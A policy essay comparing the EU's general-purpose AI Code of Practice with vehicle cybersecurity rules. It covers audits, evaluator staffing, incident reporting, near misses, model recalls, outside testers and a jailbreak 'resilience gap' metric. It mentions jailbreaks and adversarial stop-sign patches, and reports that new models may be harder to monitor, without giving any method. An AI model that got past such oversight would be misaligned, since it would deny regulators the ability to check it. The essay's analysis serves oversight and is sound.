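A carmaker can pass the audit of its cybersecurity management system and still sell a car that misses a sign with an adversarial patch on it. The Code carries a similar risk because it specifies who should oversee risks, manage them and check the company's work, but lets the company decide what risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties, provides a checklist and explains how they reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. Clear responsibilities make it more likely that somebody will deal with a jailbreak, but they don't show that the safeguards can withstand one.

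Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have made a similar point without referring to vehicles. They argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

That takes skilled staff. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* These staff also need relevant training. In Italy, a cybersecurity assessor for vehicle approval can be fully qualified without any training in machine learning, and so may not think to ask about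 adversarial patches.

Still, relying on audits is easier to defend for models than for cars, because a test track can reproduce a junction, but no set of prompts covers everything people might ask a model. The Code also requires more measurement than Regulation 155. Companies must report their evaluation results and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

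It would also be sensible to report how much work skilled testers needed to find a jailbreak, and what access and computing power they had. A figure of 200 hours would be more informative than a claim that the model refused 99.99% of prompts. It would need regular updating, because better attack software could cut 200 hours to a few minutes.

### Duties that depend on later rules

The robustness duty in Article 15 of the AI Act can't apply to cars until later vehicle rules include it. Article 55 applies directly to model providers, so it doesn't need later rules to take effect.

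Changes to the Act's timetable suggest that this matters. The 2026 amendments that delayed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products also postponed those for other high-risk AI to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare explains that the original proposal linked the delay to the readiness of standards and assessment bodies, and didn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The duties that needed more preparation were delayed, while enforcement of Article 55 began on time. This is only one case, and legislators may also have considered advanced models more urgent.

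A direct duty can still be vague. The Code often requires "appropriate" measures or methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Companies therefore have to adopt better tests as researchers develop them, even if nobody amends the Code, whereas Annex 5 of Regulation 155 still doesn't name cameras or lidars. But a company can dispute where the forefront is, just as a carmaker can dispute what counts as a "relevant risk".

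Later guidance has dealt mostly with the people involved. Besides the report on responsibilities, the AI Office has published the results of a workshop on how qualified and independent outside testers should be (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). Better testers will find more jailbreaks, but someone still has to decide how resistant a model must be. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, which could gradually settle this.

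The Commission also has an easier task with models than with cars. The same experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, so one office can question each of them. Vehicle law involves many approval authorities and existing regulations, which makes a direct duty harder to add. But the EU can at least set a deadline for adding AI requirements to another law, as it did for machinery.

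### Monitoring and updates after release

Testing can't rule out attacks that nobody has found yet, so both kinds of regulation require companies to keep monitoring their products after release. The Code suggests methods such as rewarding people who report weaknesses and following public forums. Companies must normally update the risk reports for their most capable models at least every six months, while Regulation 155 requires carmakers to report on their monitoring yearly.

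The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. A published jailbreak that nobody has used would not trigger any of these deadlines. The UN's reporting thresholds for automated driving have the same weakness.

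The Code partly fills this gap by including near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss is one of the grounds for updating a risk report. Vehicle regulators could adopt this idea by requiring companies to report a missed stop sign even if nobody was hurt.

Updates can work much better for a model that runs on the provider's own servers. The provider can add a filter for a new jailbreak and protect every user at once, whereas a retrained sign classifier may need fresh assessment before it reaches cars. But a jailbreak can also spread worldwide within minutes. Rerouting taxis around a junction within 24 hours might be a good response to an adversarial patch there, but 24 hours could be far too long to leave a jailbreak unblocked if it elicits dangerous instructions.

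Recalling a downloadable AI model would be harder than recalling a car. A Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fiat Chrysler could identify the 1.4 million vehicles in its Jeep recall and write to their owners. Nobody keeps a comparable register of downloaded models, and someone who wants to misuse one has no reason to return it or install a fix.

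Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor. End-to-end driving systems pose a similar problem.

### What vehicle regulators could borrow

AI laboratories and government institutes already publish some results of attacks on named AI models, whereas vehicle approval reports are often confidential. The researchers who reliably hid a stop sign from one production car agreed not to identify the car model.

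The Code gives outside testers a stronger position. Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and must not retaliate against those who follow the rules for responsible testing. Companies normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days after learning of them. A similar rule for cars would let buyers and authorities find out which vehicles are vulnerable. It would have to allow a longer delay for some attacks, because a printable patch could cause a fatal crash before the manufacturer has updated its cars.

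A measure from AI testing could also be useful. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between how often a system responds safely in normal use and under known jailbreaks. For a taxi, testers could compare stops at clean and patched signs:

resilience gap = stopping rate at clean signs − stopping rate at patched signs

If the taxi stops at 100% of clean signs and 70% of patched ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. A rating programme would need to publish both rates as well as the gap, because a worse taxi that stopped at 60% of clean signs and 58% of patched ones would have a gap of just 2 points. The measure also has the usual weaknesses of a fixed set of attacks.
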